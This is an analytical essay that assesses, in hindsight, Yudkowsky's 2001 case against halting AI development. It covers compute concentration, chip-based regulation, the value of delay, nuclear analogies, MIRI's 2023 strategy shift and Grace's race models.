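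Overlooking a public fact is a plain omission, but overlooking someone else's prediction is more forgivable. With enough forecasters, somebody will predict almost anything, so it matters how good the reasons for the prediction were. The test of whether a forecaster gave a possibility reasonable weight requires no special foresight. A farmer who can't know whether June will be wet is still at fault for planning only for a dry one. But this test is also the most prone to hindsight bias, so a grader should also assign probabilities to the other possible futures and check that the total is no more than 100 per cent.

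### What scaling changed

*Scaling* means improving AI mainly by training larger models with more computing power and data. Such a model is an enormous set of numbers that developers adjust repeatedly while the model processes text or other data. After 2008, and most clearly from about 2020, developers found that models kept improving as they enlarged them and their training runs. The best models came to need many thousands of chips working on one job. These chips constantly exchange results, so developers install them close together in very large data centres.

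Only a few companies supply AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that products from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Even fewer companies can manufacture the most advanced chips. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by Gwern Branwen first published in 2012, cites a count of 20 manufacturers for an old generation of chips and only five for what was then the newest. It puts the cost of a leading chip plant at about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and gives a projection of more than $32 billion for a generation due in 2028.

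Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world had more than 15 million of them by January 2026, and they needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw nearly 70 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from an electricity company.

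Ownership is also concentrated, and increasingly so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A hobbyist with ten H100s would have had less than a millionth of the world's total. Using Epoch's database of notable models, Poleg found in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

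A regulator can therefore count chips, measure electricity use and inspect buildings without understanding the software. In 2001 Yudkowsky assumed that stopping the growth of computing power would take "a planetwide shift away from computing technology". But a halt aimed at AI data centres could leave laptops, phones and most business computers alone. He now makes this argument himself in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, noting that most people don't keep dozens of top AI chips in their garages and that a ban would not have to take away existing chatbots.

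His 2001 objection that no court could verify a safe design is still a good argument against laws about how to build AI safely. A halt needs a simpler rule, a ban on large training runs, which an inspector can enforce without judging anyone's design.

Counting chips doesn't show how many are being used for training, because companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to run existing ones. According to the supplement, the amount of AI activity that could continue under a ban would depend on how well inspectors could distinguish the two uses. Inspectors would also have to look well beyond the best-known developers. By one Epoch AI estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025.

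### Forecasters who expected cheap machines

The writers who took computing power most seriously expected it to become cheap. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that the retina makes about ten million detections of edges and motion a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put its computing power at 100 trillion instructions a second.

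As a check, he pointed to Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion the year before. He rated it at 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a human brain, and thought it plausible that a great player could apply that share of his brain to chess.

Moravec had been making such estimates since the 1970s, and his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) described how they had changed. The last row of the table comes from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book.

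| Forecast | Estimate of the brain's computing power, in operations a second | Machine expected to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, built in about ten years for a few billion dollars |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion | A cheap computer, at around $1,000, in the 2020s |
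| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10,000 trillion | $1,000 worth of computing around 2023, and one cent's worth around 2037 |

The oldest forecast, Moravec's, looks the most modern. He imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo space programme, in which researchers would develop the algorithms on a growing computer. By his account, he gave up the idea because nobody was going to pay for it. AI researchers had been stuck for decades with machines that did about a million operations a second. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected an Apollo project for AI, and by the mid-1980s even one supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely. He began instead to estimate when the necessary computing power would be cheap enough for researchers to do without a rich sponsor. He wrote this history thirty years after the first forecast, so he may have remembered it as neater than it was.

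In his 1998 paper, Moravec gave an economic reason for expecting AI to wait for cheap machines. The best supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no point in using one to make a single artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Chips improved about as dramatically as he expected. One H100 can do far more than 100 trillion simple operations a second, which by his reckoning should have been enough for a mind, although these are not quite the operations he was counting. He did not foresee how much companies would spend on such chips, which developers now buy by the hundred thousand.

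Yet the same paper contains a good reason to spend the money. Moravec noted that robots, unlike animals, can copy what they have learned. He expected manufacturers to process large sets of training data on factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy the results into huge numbers of robots. If developers can copy a trained program a million times, even a very expensive training run may pay for itself. This is close to how AI companies work today, so the paper partly meets the test of contemporary prediction. But modern readers notice the passage because of what happened later. Moravec gave it part of a paragraph and did not base his own forecast on it.

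Other researchers doubted that computing power was the obstacle. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, held in the 1970s that existing computers were good enough and that AI lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Yudkowsky leaned the same way, and told Horgan in 2016 that "AI is a software problem" and that nobody could use Moore's law to predict when it would arrive. He may have been slow to change his mind, but Branwen, who had studied chip factories in detail, also wrote in 2012 that hardware progress mattered most for copying human brains into computers, and that AI built from scratch might need much less. It is hard to blame a generalist for not foreseeing scaling in 2001 when a specialist still didn't expect it in 2012.

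### Early proposals to restrict hardware

The high cost of chip plants was publicly known well before 2001. In the mid-1990s Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, spoke about how fast manufacturing costs were rising, and people began to call this rise Moore's Second Law. Moravec mentions that in 1996 writers in scientific magazines and major newspapers worried about plants that would cost a "prohibitive billion dollars". An author could therefore have known by 2001 that chip production depended on a small number of expensive factories.

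It was less clear that chip plants would keep getting larger and more expensive. Moravec thought the newspapers had misread the evidence. Smaller, less expensive plants could make the same chips, though at a higher cost per chip, and he thought manufacturers built huge ones only because the market was so large and competitive. For a while the trend seemed to stop. According to a 2003 article that Branwen quotes, Moore's Second Law implied that plants should have cost $10 billion by then, but they cost about $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s. Branwen later replied to the point about smaller plants that if a government forced manufacturers to use them, chips would become more expensive and progress would slow, which is what the regulator would want.

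In 2001, Yudkowsky raised and rejected the idea of halting Moore's law. The software engineer Anthony Berglas developed it into a proposal in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008, revised until at least 2012), which called for a moratorium on producing faster computers. He argued that a small team of clever programmers anywhere might finish an AI, but that nobody can make advanced chips in a garage. He compared chips to plutonium and enriched uranium, which are much harder to make than the bomb itself.

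Berglas was thinking of computers in general, not data centres. He reasoned that an ordinary computer could understand speech almost as well as a person, and that people use more than 0.01 per cent of the brain for this. A machine 10,000 times as fast as a desktop computer would therefore probably match a whole brain. He concluded that computers were already close to dangerous, especially if someone linked many of them together. Ideally, he wrote, the world would make new processors weaker and destroy existing ones. He suggested returning to the power of a desktop computer of about 1990, which he thought enough for nearly everything except games with elaborate graphics.

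Berglas's proposal is almost the planetwide turn away from computing that Yudkowsky had called unrealistic. It shows that the idea of controlling AI through chips existed by 2008. But the version that looks most practicable now would limit only large concentrations of AI chips, and it makes sense only if dangerous AI needs such concentrations. Yudkowsky could not easily have answered Berglas in his 2008 chapter, since Berglas cites a 2006 version of it.

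Branwen's essay, which mentions Berglas as a forerunner, made a more careful case. It argued that terrorists could not slow chip progress but governments could, by regulating the factories. Moore's law had held for some 60 years, but in that time nobody had seriously tried to stop it, and governments had subsidised the research. This is another untested conditional, because progress made with state support is little evidence of what would happen if states tried to prevent it.

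### Whether claim 2 was only early

A defender of claim 2 can say that it has no deadline and that its main mechanism still works. The cost of reaching a given level of ability has kept falling because both algorithms and chips have improved. Yudkowsky still took this seriously in 2023, when he called for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power used to train any AI. DatacenterDynamics reported that he wanted the ceiling lowered over the years to make up for better training methods.

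Some arithmetic shows how much the time scale can vary. Suppose that training a certain dangerous AI costs $1 billion today and that a small group can spend $10,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 100,000, which takes nearly 17 halvings:

- If only hardware improves, and halves the cost every two years, the group waits about 33 years.
- If better algorithms also halve the cost every year, the wait is about 11 years.
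- If governments freeze the hardware but algorithms keep improving at that rate, it is about 17 years.

The rates are assumptions, although a halving every two years is roughly the pace Yudkowsky expected of chips in 2001. In all three cases, the small group can eventually develop AI. But Yudkowsky had described relinquishment as letting the wrong people develop AI in return for "a few years" of delay, and claim 2 gives no reason to expect so short a delay. The length matters because someone who would reject relinquishment for a three-year delay might accept it for a thirty-year one.

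Open-weight models provide a faster route. Their developers publish the trained weights, so anybody with suitable hardware can run and modify a model that only a large company could have trained. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models. A lone hacker today can use AI far beyond anything that existed in 2001, and no government can recall the copies. But the hacker depends on someone else having paid for the training. A halt to large training runs would also stop the supply of stronger open models, although the existing ones would remain and people could keep improving them.

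Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more radical objection. In a comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that superintelligence "doesn't require much compute, just ideas", and that researchers are already developing the ideas. He favours delay where possible, but expects someone to build superintelligence eventually. If he is right, scaling is a temporary stage, and control of data centres will stop working once somebody finds a better method. Byrnes described the comment as a whole as about 75 per cent his honest opinion and 25 per cent devil's advocacy.

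The human brain is the best evidence for his view, since it works without a data centre. Berglas made a related argument from the human genome, which would fit on a compact disc. He calculated that the part responsible for the difference in intelligence between people and chimpanzees might be as small as 0.01 megabytes, so a few clever insights might be enough to produce AI quite suddenly. But a short program may still need long and expensive training. Berglas himself noted that babies aren't born intelligent, and his genetic estimate leaves out everything they learn afterwards.

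AI developers also need computing power to run experiments that test new ideas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists research, alongside training and everyday use, among the reasons the largest developers need it. A limit on hardware would probably slow the search for methods that need less of it, though how much is uncertain because some discoveries need only small experiments or none. Byrnes's view has not been refuted, but so far nobody has built a leading model with the resources of a lone hacker.

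The grade for claim 2 depends on the measure and the deadline the grader uses. Computing power did keep growing, and a given level of AI did become cheaper, but events have not followed the predicted order. After 25 years, small groups can run and adapt strong models but cannot build the best ones, and their share of the computing power has become tiny. If the measure is whether small groups are falling further behind the leaders in what they can build, the evidence counts against the claim. The 75 to 95 per cent confidence that Yudkowsky's wording conveys was too high for a deadline of 2026, but a probability in that range would be defensible with no deadline, because the claim could still come true.

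### Where the blame lies

The failure to foresee scaling was mostly excusable. The relevant facts were public, but even people who studied hardware closely did not connect them. The decisive change was that companies became willing to spend billions on training, which a careful author in 2001 could reasonably have thought unlikely.

In his passage on relinquishment, Yudkowsky described AI passing from nations to factions to people in basements, without mentioning the uncertainty about computing power. This omission is hard to excuse, because he had discussed that uncertainty a few pages earlier. He wrote that nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need. He noted that the largest supercomputers were gaining power faster than single chips, so the best-funded projects would pull further ahead of a hacker with one machine. He also considered the possibility that differences in funding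 would matter much more than differences in the researchers' intelligence.

He also did not estimate how long each stage would last, though Moravec's forecast could have supplied a rough figure. It implied that the largest supercomputers would match a brain by about 2008 and that cheap machines would do so in the 2020s. For about 15 years in between, only the owners of machines costing tens of millions of dollars would have had enough computing power, and governments could have found most of those machines. So even if hardware became cheap as forecast, there would first have been a period when control might be feasible.

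A better version of claim 2 would have described at least three futures. AI might need only new ideas, or computers that soon became cheap, or machines so large that few organisations could afford them. Assigning the third a probability of 10 to 20 per cent in 2001 seems reasonable, given Moravec's remark about factory computers and the known cost of chip plants.

Including a future in which AI needed huge machines would not have changed the conclusion much. Suppose a lasting ban had a 1 per cent chance of success if AI needed only ideas or cheap computers, and a 20 per cent chance if it needed huge machines. If the probability that it needed huge machines was 15 per cent, the ban's overall chance was just under 4 per cent, which still fits a fair reading of "implausible to the point of impossibility". But more than three-quarters of that chance comes from the future Yudkowsky left out. If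 he had included it, his readers would have known that the case against a ban depended on AI staying cheap to build, and that they should reconsider it if the leading projects began to need enormous computers.

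## Errors of reasoning that could have been seen at the time

An error of reasoning is a fault that a careful reader could have shown with the facts and arguments available when a text appeared. Examples include a contradiction between two pages, a conflict with a public fact, and a fault that a contemporary identified in a good objection. Faults that became visible only after companies began to build enormous data centres are excluded.

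The cut-off for Yudkowsky's later text, a chapter published in 2008, is earlier than its publication date because a draft is dated 31 August 2006. In that draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could find no major works on the global risks of AI to cite. He therefore had few critics to learn from, which is a fair excuse for missing an objection but not for contradicting himself.

### Treating delay as worthless

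The 2001 case against relinquishment moves quickly from the claim that nobody can stop AI for ever to the advice not to try. Yudkowsky opened his policy chapter by discussing people who "try to stop change entirely", and answered that society never stands still. He did not assess a halt of twenty or thirty years. This criticism applies less to Kurzweil, who accepted limits on particular designs and praised the biologists' moratorium.

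Yudkowsky set a strict standard because he thought a single uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity. He had considered delay, but believed it would do more harm than good because computing power would keep growing and humanity would have to face nanotechnology without a Friendly AI to help.

Yudkowsky concluded that delaying research on Friendly AI would not make it any easier to achieve, because faster computers would not obviously help with Friendliness. But he did not consider delaying AI while that research continued. Later in the same chapter, he wrote that he expected to improve his theory "with time and experience". He also thought that safety might come to depend on how widely AI researchers accepted such a theory, and persuading them would take years.

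A reader in 2001 could have put these passages together and seen that delay had an advantage as well as a drawback. If researchers had a 5 per cent chance each year of finding a workable theory, ten extra years would give them a 40 per cent chance of finding it before anyone built a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky expected a ban to cripple the theoretical work too, but a government can ban building a machine without banning research on how to make it safe.

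He was also inconsistent about how long the delay would be. In one passage he spoke of a few years, but in another he said that a movement strong enough to ban AI would "considerably slow down" its development relative to computing power, which he counted as a drawback.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described the habit behind this mistake. In her experience, people who worry about AI treat any delay that can't last forever as no delay at all, and any rule that misses one dangerous project as useless. She replied that one year of delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, of which only a tiny part has to be useful. She added that relations between countries can improve in that time, and that public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when covid spread. She admitted that this diagnosis might be unfair.

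By 2006 Yudkowsky had corrected much of the mistake. In the draft of his later chapter, he advised readers to ask how far they could realistically speed up or slow down a technology, instead of thinking in terms of developing it or not. He accepted that a mass movement can sometimes succeed if it has decades. But he returned to the old argument in a later essay, quoted by Grace, where he wrote that if all the powerful developers held back together, this "just delays this time limit – it does not lift it".

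This is the clearest error in the 2001 text. It only slightly weakens claim 1, which is about a permanent and universal ban, but it does much more to weaken the advice not to campaign, because a campaign that could not stop AI permanently might still have delayed it long enough to be useful.

### The wrong nuclear test

Yudkowsky said that anyone who hoped to halt the growth of computing power should first get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons. The comparison was reasonable for a halt to computing growth in particular, because computers were already widespread and people would have had to surrender something they owned and relied on, as nuclear powers would.

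Nuclear disarmament is a poor test of whether AI could have been banned, because it is a harder task. Disarmament requires a government to destroy weapons that protect it from its rivals, whereas a ban on AI in 2001 would have required governments not to acquire something that nobody had. A failure to disarm therefore doesn't show that a ban on AI would have failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer comparison, because most of the states that joined it promised not to build a weapon they didn't have. Its record was much better than experts had predicted.

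Non-proliferation is also an imperfect parallel, because the treaty tolerated some nuclear powers, while Yudkowsky was discussing a technology that nobody could be allowed to build even once. Someone who had chosen the better precedent could still have concluded that a permanent ban would fail, but would have found it harder to argue that no useful restraint was possible.

Yudkowsky made a second such comparison when he argued that if humanity could decide not to develop AI, it could more easily end world hunger or turn every nation into a liberal democracy. This assumes that humanity has a single quantity of "social unity", so that people who fail at one common task must also fail at any harder one. The ozone treaty was evidence against this in 2001, because industrial countries had almost stopped making CFCs while hunger was still widespread and many countries were dictatorships. Cooperation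 depends on how much each government has to give up and whether it can tell if the others are cheating, and both vary from problem to problem.

### High ambitions for engineering, low ones for politics

Grace mainly objects that people judged technical and political plans by different standards. In her mock conversation, some people propose to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, admit that this is ambitious, work on it for fifteen years and give up. When others suggest stopping dangerous AI instead, the first group replies that trying to coordinate so many people would be delusional. Grace remarks that if Yudkowsky had shown the same "can't do attitude" towards technical safety in 2005, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

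She wrote this in 2022 about conversations in her own part of the AI safety community, but the 2001 text already contains the contrast. Yudkowsky demanded worldwide nuclear disarmament before he would take a halt to computing seriously. His own plan relied on making an AI Friendly, which he expected to take at most about a tenth as much programming work as the rest of the AI. He acknowledged that this was a prediction of his paper's theory. He had no working AI on which to test the theory, and he didn't ask for a test case before recommending that people support the plan.

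Yudkowsky's best defence is that technical and political problems are difficult in different ways. One team can solve a technical problem without asking permission, and the laws of nature don't change in response to its work, whereas a political campaign has to overcome opponents who fight back. In the 2006 draft, he pointed out that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but still vastly easier than bringing about global political change.

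Yudkowsky preferred a plan that needed few people, but the number of people a plan needs doesn't determine how likely it is to work. One person can try to build a perpetual motion machine without anyone's cooperation, but the attempt will fail. Yudkowsky himself described building the first powerful AI safely as extremely difficult, with no second chance. A fair comparison would have roughly estimated the chance of success for both this plan and giving up AI development.

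Grace also argues that people imagine coordination to be harder than it usually is. They picture every country signing an agreement that each would secretly like to break. But people don't need a treaty to avoid eating sand, because they know it would be bad for them. If building a certain AI would probably kill its builders, then spreading good information could achieve much of what a treaty would.

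Social disapproval can also help. AI Impacts suggests that if Pfizer had deliberately infected volunteers to test a covid vaccine, against medical ethics and regulators' rules, it would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps gone out of business. These mechanisms help less against the few people whom nobody can persuade, and in Yudkowsky's scenario a few people are enough.

The charge is therefore partly right. Yudkowsky had good reason to look first for a plan that a small group could carry out, but he asked for far less evidence that it would work than he asked of his opponents.

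### Explaining opponents by their psychology

Yudkowsky said people kept proposing relinquishment because they wanted to do something about a threat, even if it was the wrong thing, and because they flinched from unpleasant possibilities. In his defence, he gave most of this psychological diagnosis after arguing that relinquishment was impossible, so he was explaining a belief he thought he had already refuted. He also used the diagnosis to predict that people who could not accept the possibility of failure would not plan for it, and would not notice if their campaign helped the wrong projects.

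That prediction needed evidence about actual advocates, and Yudkowsky offered none. The one advocate he discussed by name, Joy, was a poor example, because Joy had considered space colonies and defensive shields before settling on relinquishment and acknowledged how hard it would be to verify. Yudkowsky also claimed, in the first paragraph of the chapter and before any argument about feasibility, that people who flinch from a technology come to need the belief that it can be stopped.

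The explanation also fits too many people. Someone who hears that AI might destroy the world and immediately starts an institute to build better AI may be satisfying the same urge to do something. If the same psychology can explain both sides, it is no reason to prefer either. Anyone could have noticed this in 2001. The error weakens claim 4, because Yudkowsky relied on this explanation when he predicted that campaigners would do harm without noticing or caring. It doesn't affect his arguments about coalitions or computing power.

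### The rival project

Yudkowsky's institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had its own project to build the technology that Joy wanted to give up. According to MIRI (2024), its founders set out in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI says it shifted its focus to making AI safe in about 2003, so the attack on relinquishment came out while the institute was still changing its focus.

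The ambition to build lasted for years. In the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's transcript *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and that he did not expect it to start. He described MIRI's mission as "just go do it", and its strategy as finding people who could work out the theory and enough money to pay them.

An interest of this kind does not refute an argument, because the soundness of its steps doesn't depend on who wrote them. Yudkowsky may also have joined the project because he already believed the argument. Joy helped to run a computer company, so he appeared to be arguing against his own interest, but that doesn't make him right.

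An author's interest in a conclusion is still a good reason to check the argument. An author with a project to defend would probably have argued against relinquishment whether or not the case was strong, so the fact that he did is weak evidence that it was. He may also have looked harder for objections to other plans than to his own. The claims that most need checking are those he asks readers to take on trust. In the 2001 text, these include the claims that Friendliness would take little extra effort, which turned out to be the most important, that a good campaign was "spectacularly unlikely", and that supporting Friendly AI was the most effective thing an interested person could do.

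### New facts or old mistakes

MIRI now puts policy and public communication ahead of research, and wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It says it changed its strategy in 2023 because the situation had changed, and gives two main reasons. First, it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Its leaders had already admitted in December 2020 that the line of research they began in 2017 had "largely failed", and in 2022 and 2023 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of them more than they had expected. Second, the public and policymakers were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for a halt was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and at a US Senate forum the majority leader asked those present how likely they thought an AI catastrophe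 was.

MIRI wrote that policy efforts to bring about a halt seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. So it could have changed its position because it lost confidence in the alternative, even if it thought only slightly better of a halt than before. At least one staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the change. She expected more from influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years.

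The timing of Yudkowsky's change of position gives MIRI's account some support. He was still using a version of the old argument in the passages Grace quoted in December 2022, and he called for a worldwide halt in March 2023. Someone who had slowly recognized a mistake from 2001 would probably not have changed position so abruptly. But an error can remain in an argument for twenty years until new facts lead its author to re-examine it, so the timing can't show that the old reasoning was sound.

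The cryptographer Wei Dai thinks that better reasoning would have been enough. In December 2025, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he argued that MIRI's plan of about 2013 to build a world-altering Friendly AI was bad even on the evidence of the time, and even if making AI safe had turned out to be technically easy. He gave five reasons:

- The plan relied on new and disputed philosophy about what is good, which its own authors had devised.
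- A small team could not be confident that it had found every hidden safety problem. If it was careful it would never switch the AI on, and the plan would be pointless. If it did switch it on, it would be reckless.
- At some stage, a small group would have had the power to change or destroy the world.
- Most people would not have trusted the group with this if they had known.
- The plan predictably encouraged others, including the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention.

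Dai argues against the plan to build a Friendly AI, so his reasons bear much more on claim 5, the advice to accelerate a preferred technology, than on claim 1, that no sufficient coalition could form. Someone could accept all five reasons and still believe that nobody can stop AI.

He has evidence that he disagreed at the time. In 2004 he suggested that the institute might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI and studying ways to increase human intelligence, so a contemporary had thought of an alternative. But the passage he quotes contains none of the five reasons, and he acknowledges that he had not yet worked out the idea of hidden or "illegible" safety problems in its present form. The passage also dates from three years after *Creating Friendly AI*, so it is better evidence of what Yudkowsky could have known when he wrote the later chapter.

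Yudkowsky addressed the worry about a small group's power in the 2001 text. He wrote that a mature Friendly AI would not obey its programmers more readily than anyone else, and would find and correct their unconscious prejudices. But this would be true only if the design worked, and Dai doubts that a small team could know whether it did. When a commenter suggested that a team could check everything repeatedly, Dai replied that experts had published security proofs for encryption systems that others broke years later because an assumption in the proof was wrong. These errors went unnoticed for years even though cryptographers have an easier problem and thousands of people looking for mistakes.

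Byrnes disagreed in a comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, saying that Dai had combined two decisions, trying to build a Friendly AI and warning loudly that powerful AI was coming. He thought the warnings might have sped up the race, but doubted that the plan to build a Friendly AI had. He guessed that DeepMind's founder expected MIRI to fail and saw it as a safety group, not a competitor.

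Byrnes also argued that Dai's first four objections apply to anyone who builds superintelligence. A project run by a consortium of governments would look more legitimate, but it too would rely on disputed philosophy and might overlook hidden dangers. He had understood the case for MIRI's plan to be that it was very bad and every other plan was worse. If so, listing the plan's faults cannot refute that case, and a critic has to compare the plan with an alternative. If the alternative is that nobody builds superintelligence, the two sides have to settle whether that is feasible.

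Byrnes is right that Dai needed a comparison. Dai's alternative was to delay AI while using cloning or embryo selection to raise a generation of exceptionally intelligent researchers. Byrnes replied that existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so more of them might bring the same disaster sooner. Yudkowsky also considered human enhancement in the 2006 draft. He expected it to arrive too late, but said he was not strongly confident and might change jobs if a better method appeared. MIRI reports that he and his co-author Nate Soares now think people should enhance human intelligence before trying to solve the technical problem.

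Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, at first doubted that building a Friendly AI had been MIRI's main plan. In the decade he had known its researchers, they had seemed to be working on the theory, encouraging a wider research field and trying to make decision-makers more sensible. Rereading the old discussions made him more convinced that the debate had been real. He gave Dai some credit for being right early, but thought Yudkowsky should lose little credit because he had repeatedly said that the other view had a substantial chance of being correct. That defence works better for the later chapter than for the 2001 text, which was far less tentative about relinquishment.

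Both explanations are partly right. Nobody in 2001 could have known how voters and senators would react in 2023. MIRI's surprise at the reaction is weaker evidence that the public had changed than it seems, though, because the institute had mostly addressed technical audiences before then. The failure of particular research programmes was also new information. But a reader in 2001 could already have seen that Yudkowsky was relying on an untested theory when he wrote that Friendliness would take little effort.

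### The argument of 2025

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, could almost be a reply to the 2001 text. They write that humanity "absolutely has the ability to impede technological progress". In 2001 Yudkowsky cited the failure to abolish nuclear weapons as evidence against restraint. In the supplement, nuclear fission is the classic example of successful control, because private companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight. Other examples are drugs, housing and hairdressing, which requires a licence in every American state. Yudkowsky and Soares think much of this regulation is excessive, and say it would be tragic to restrain medicine and energy but not a technology that would kill everyone.

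These examples refute the idea that technology always advances whatever governments do, but they don't show that rival powers could enforce a worldwide ban. Most of the rules are national, and they tolerate some violations. A state that licenses hairdressers is in no danger if other countries don't, whereas a single foreign developer who ignored a ban on AI might be enough to cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

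The supplement also repeats the mistake of attributing opponents' views to a defect in their thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, in their experience, people who say humanity can't stop the race simply don't understand that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky himself is a counterexample, because in the passages Grace quotes he understood the danger and still argued that companies could not just decide not to build such an AI.

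Still, the two texts contradict each other less than they seem to. In 2001 Yudkowsky asked whether humanity could prevent anyone from ever building AI, and in 2025 he and Soares asked whether it could hold AI back. MIRI wants a moratorium that lasts until people understand the dangers far better, not relinquishment, and says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. As Byrnes understands it, Yudkowsky now thinks the world might gain a decade or two and would then need another plan. On that reading, Yudkowsky could still hold claim 1 in its strict form, but he has clearly abandoned the view that delay isn't worth fighting for.

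### Grading claims 3 and 5

The reasoning for claim 3, that a partial ban favours the careless, is good but incomplete. People who care about safety are more likely to obey a ban, so those who keep working will tend to be less careful. But Yudkowsky compared only who would lead with and without a ban, and left out how likely the leader was to succeed in each case.

Suppose that without a ban there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody builds a powerful AI within thirty years, and a 25 per cent chance that the builder is careless. The chance of a careless AI is then 20 per cent. Suppose a ban cuts the chance that anyone succeeds to 20 per cent, but makes it 75 per cent likely that the builder is careless. The chance of a careless AI falls to 15 per cent, even though any successful builder is three times as likely to be careless. The ban also cuts the chance of a careful AI from 60 to 5 per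 cent. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on the benefits people would lose and on whether a careful builder could make the AI safe, because it matters much less who builds the AI if care could not make it safe.

Yudkowsky's own text included a reason to want fewer AI projects. He wrote that if computers became so powerful that careless methods worked faster than careful ones, humanity might survive ten leading AI projects but not a hundred. In that case, a ban that removed most of the hundred could help if it didn't remove only the careful ones.

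Claim 3 also assumes that outsiders would keep going. Grace examined this with a simple two-player game. Building AI costs 1 unit. If only one player builds and the world survives, that player takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is a chance *p* of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units. Grace worked out the case in which *p* is 50 per cent. More generally, a player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20*p*, compared with 0 if neither builds. If the other player is already building, joining in gives −1 − 10*p*, and staying out gives −10. Building alone is therefore better than not building only if *p* is below 45 per cent, and joining in is better than staying out only if *p* is below 90 per cent.

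| Chance that building causes a disaster | Best choice if the other player holds back | Best choice if the other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| Between 45% and 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

The exact thresholds have no significance, because Grace invented the payoffs. But the table shows that rivals don't always gain by breaking an agreement. In the middle row, each rival wants to do what the other does, a situation that game theorists had studied for decades before 2001. Each government's choice depends on how dangerous it *believes* AI to be. Hardly any government in 2001 believed AI was dangerous at all, so Yudkowsky was right to expect some of them to ignore a ban. But he was wrong to treat this as fixed, since a successful campaign would have changed what governments believed.

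Grace also tried a more detailed model in which a careful player can divide its effort between safety and speed. In one case, the other player cares only about speed but gets half the benefit of the careful player's safety work. The careful player then does best by putting all its effort into safety and letting the other win. Other assumptions give different results, and she thinks the models are probably not very good. They still show that even if the careless will get there first, it doesn't necessarily follow that careful people should race.

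Claim 3's prediction about bans is conditional and hasn't been tested, so it can't be graded as a forecast. Judged as reasoning, it should pass on the direction of the effect but fail on the conclusion that a partial ban would be worse than none.

The best argument for claim 5 is that support for a preferred technology helps at once, while a ban needs political power first. That argument is still good. Working on the theory of safe AI was a sensible choice for a handful of people in 2001 with no influence over governments, and hardly anyone else was doing it.

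But the institute wanted to build the AI as well as develop theory, and a project that makes AI easier to build may also help people who ignore safety. Yudkowsky recognized that public support might speed up AI in general, and he counted this as an advantage because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. That made sense only if somebody could make the AI Friendly in time, so the argument again depended on his untested estimate of how much work that would take.

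He also compared too few options. His 2001 policy chapter compared selective support with regulation and relinquishment, and Friendly AI with nanotechnology. It did not consider speeding up human enhancement, which would have been selective support for a different technology, or combining safety research with a campaign to slow AI down. Claim 5 was therefore reasonable advice about where a small group might start, but the evidence available in 2001 did not justify calling it the most effective course for everyone else who cared about the outcome.

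## What "infeasible" means when nobody has tried

Yudkowsky's claim 1 was that no coalition capable of stopping AI could form. Nobody had tried to form one when he wrote, so judging the claim depends on what it means to say people can't do something they have never attempted. Political philosophers have written about this mostly since 2001, so it would be unfair to expect him to have used their definitions, but they help in working out what he could have meant.

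### Success if one tries

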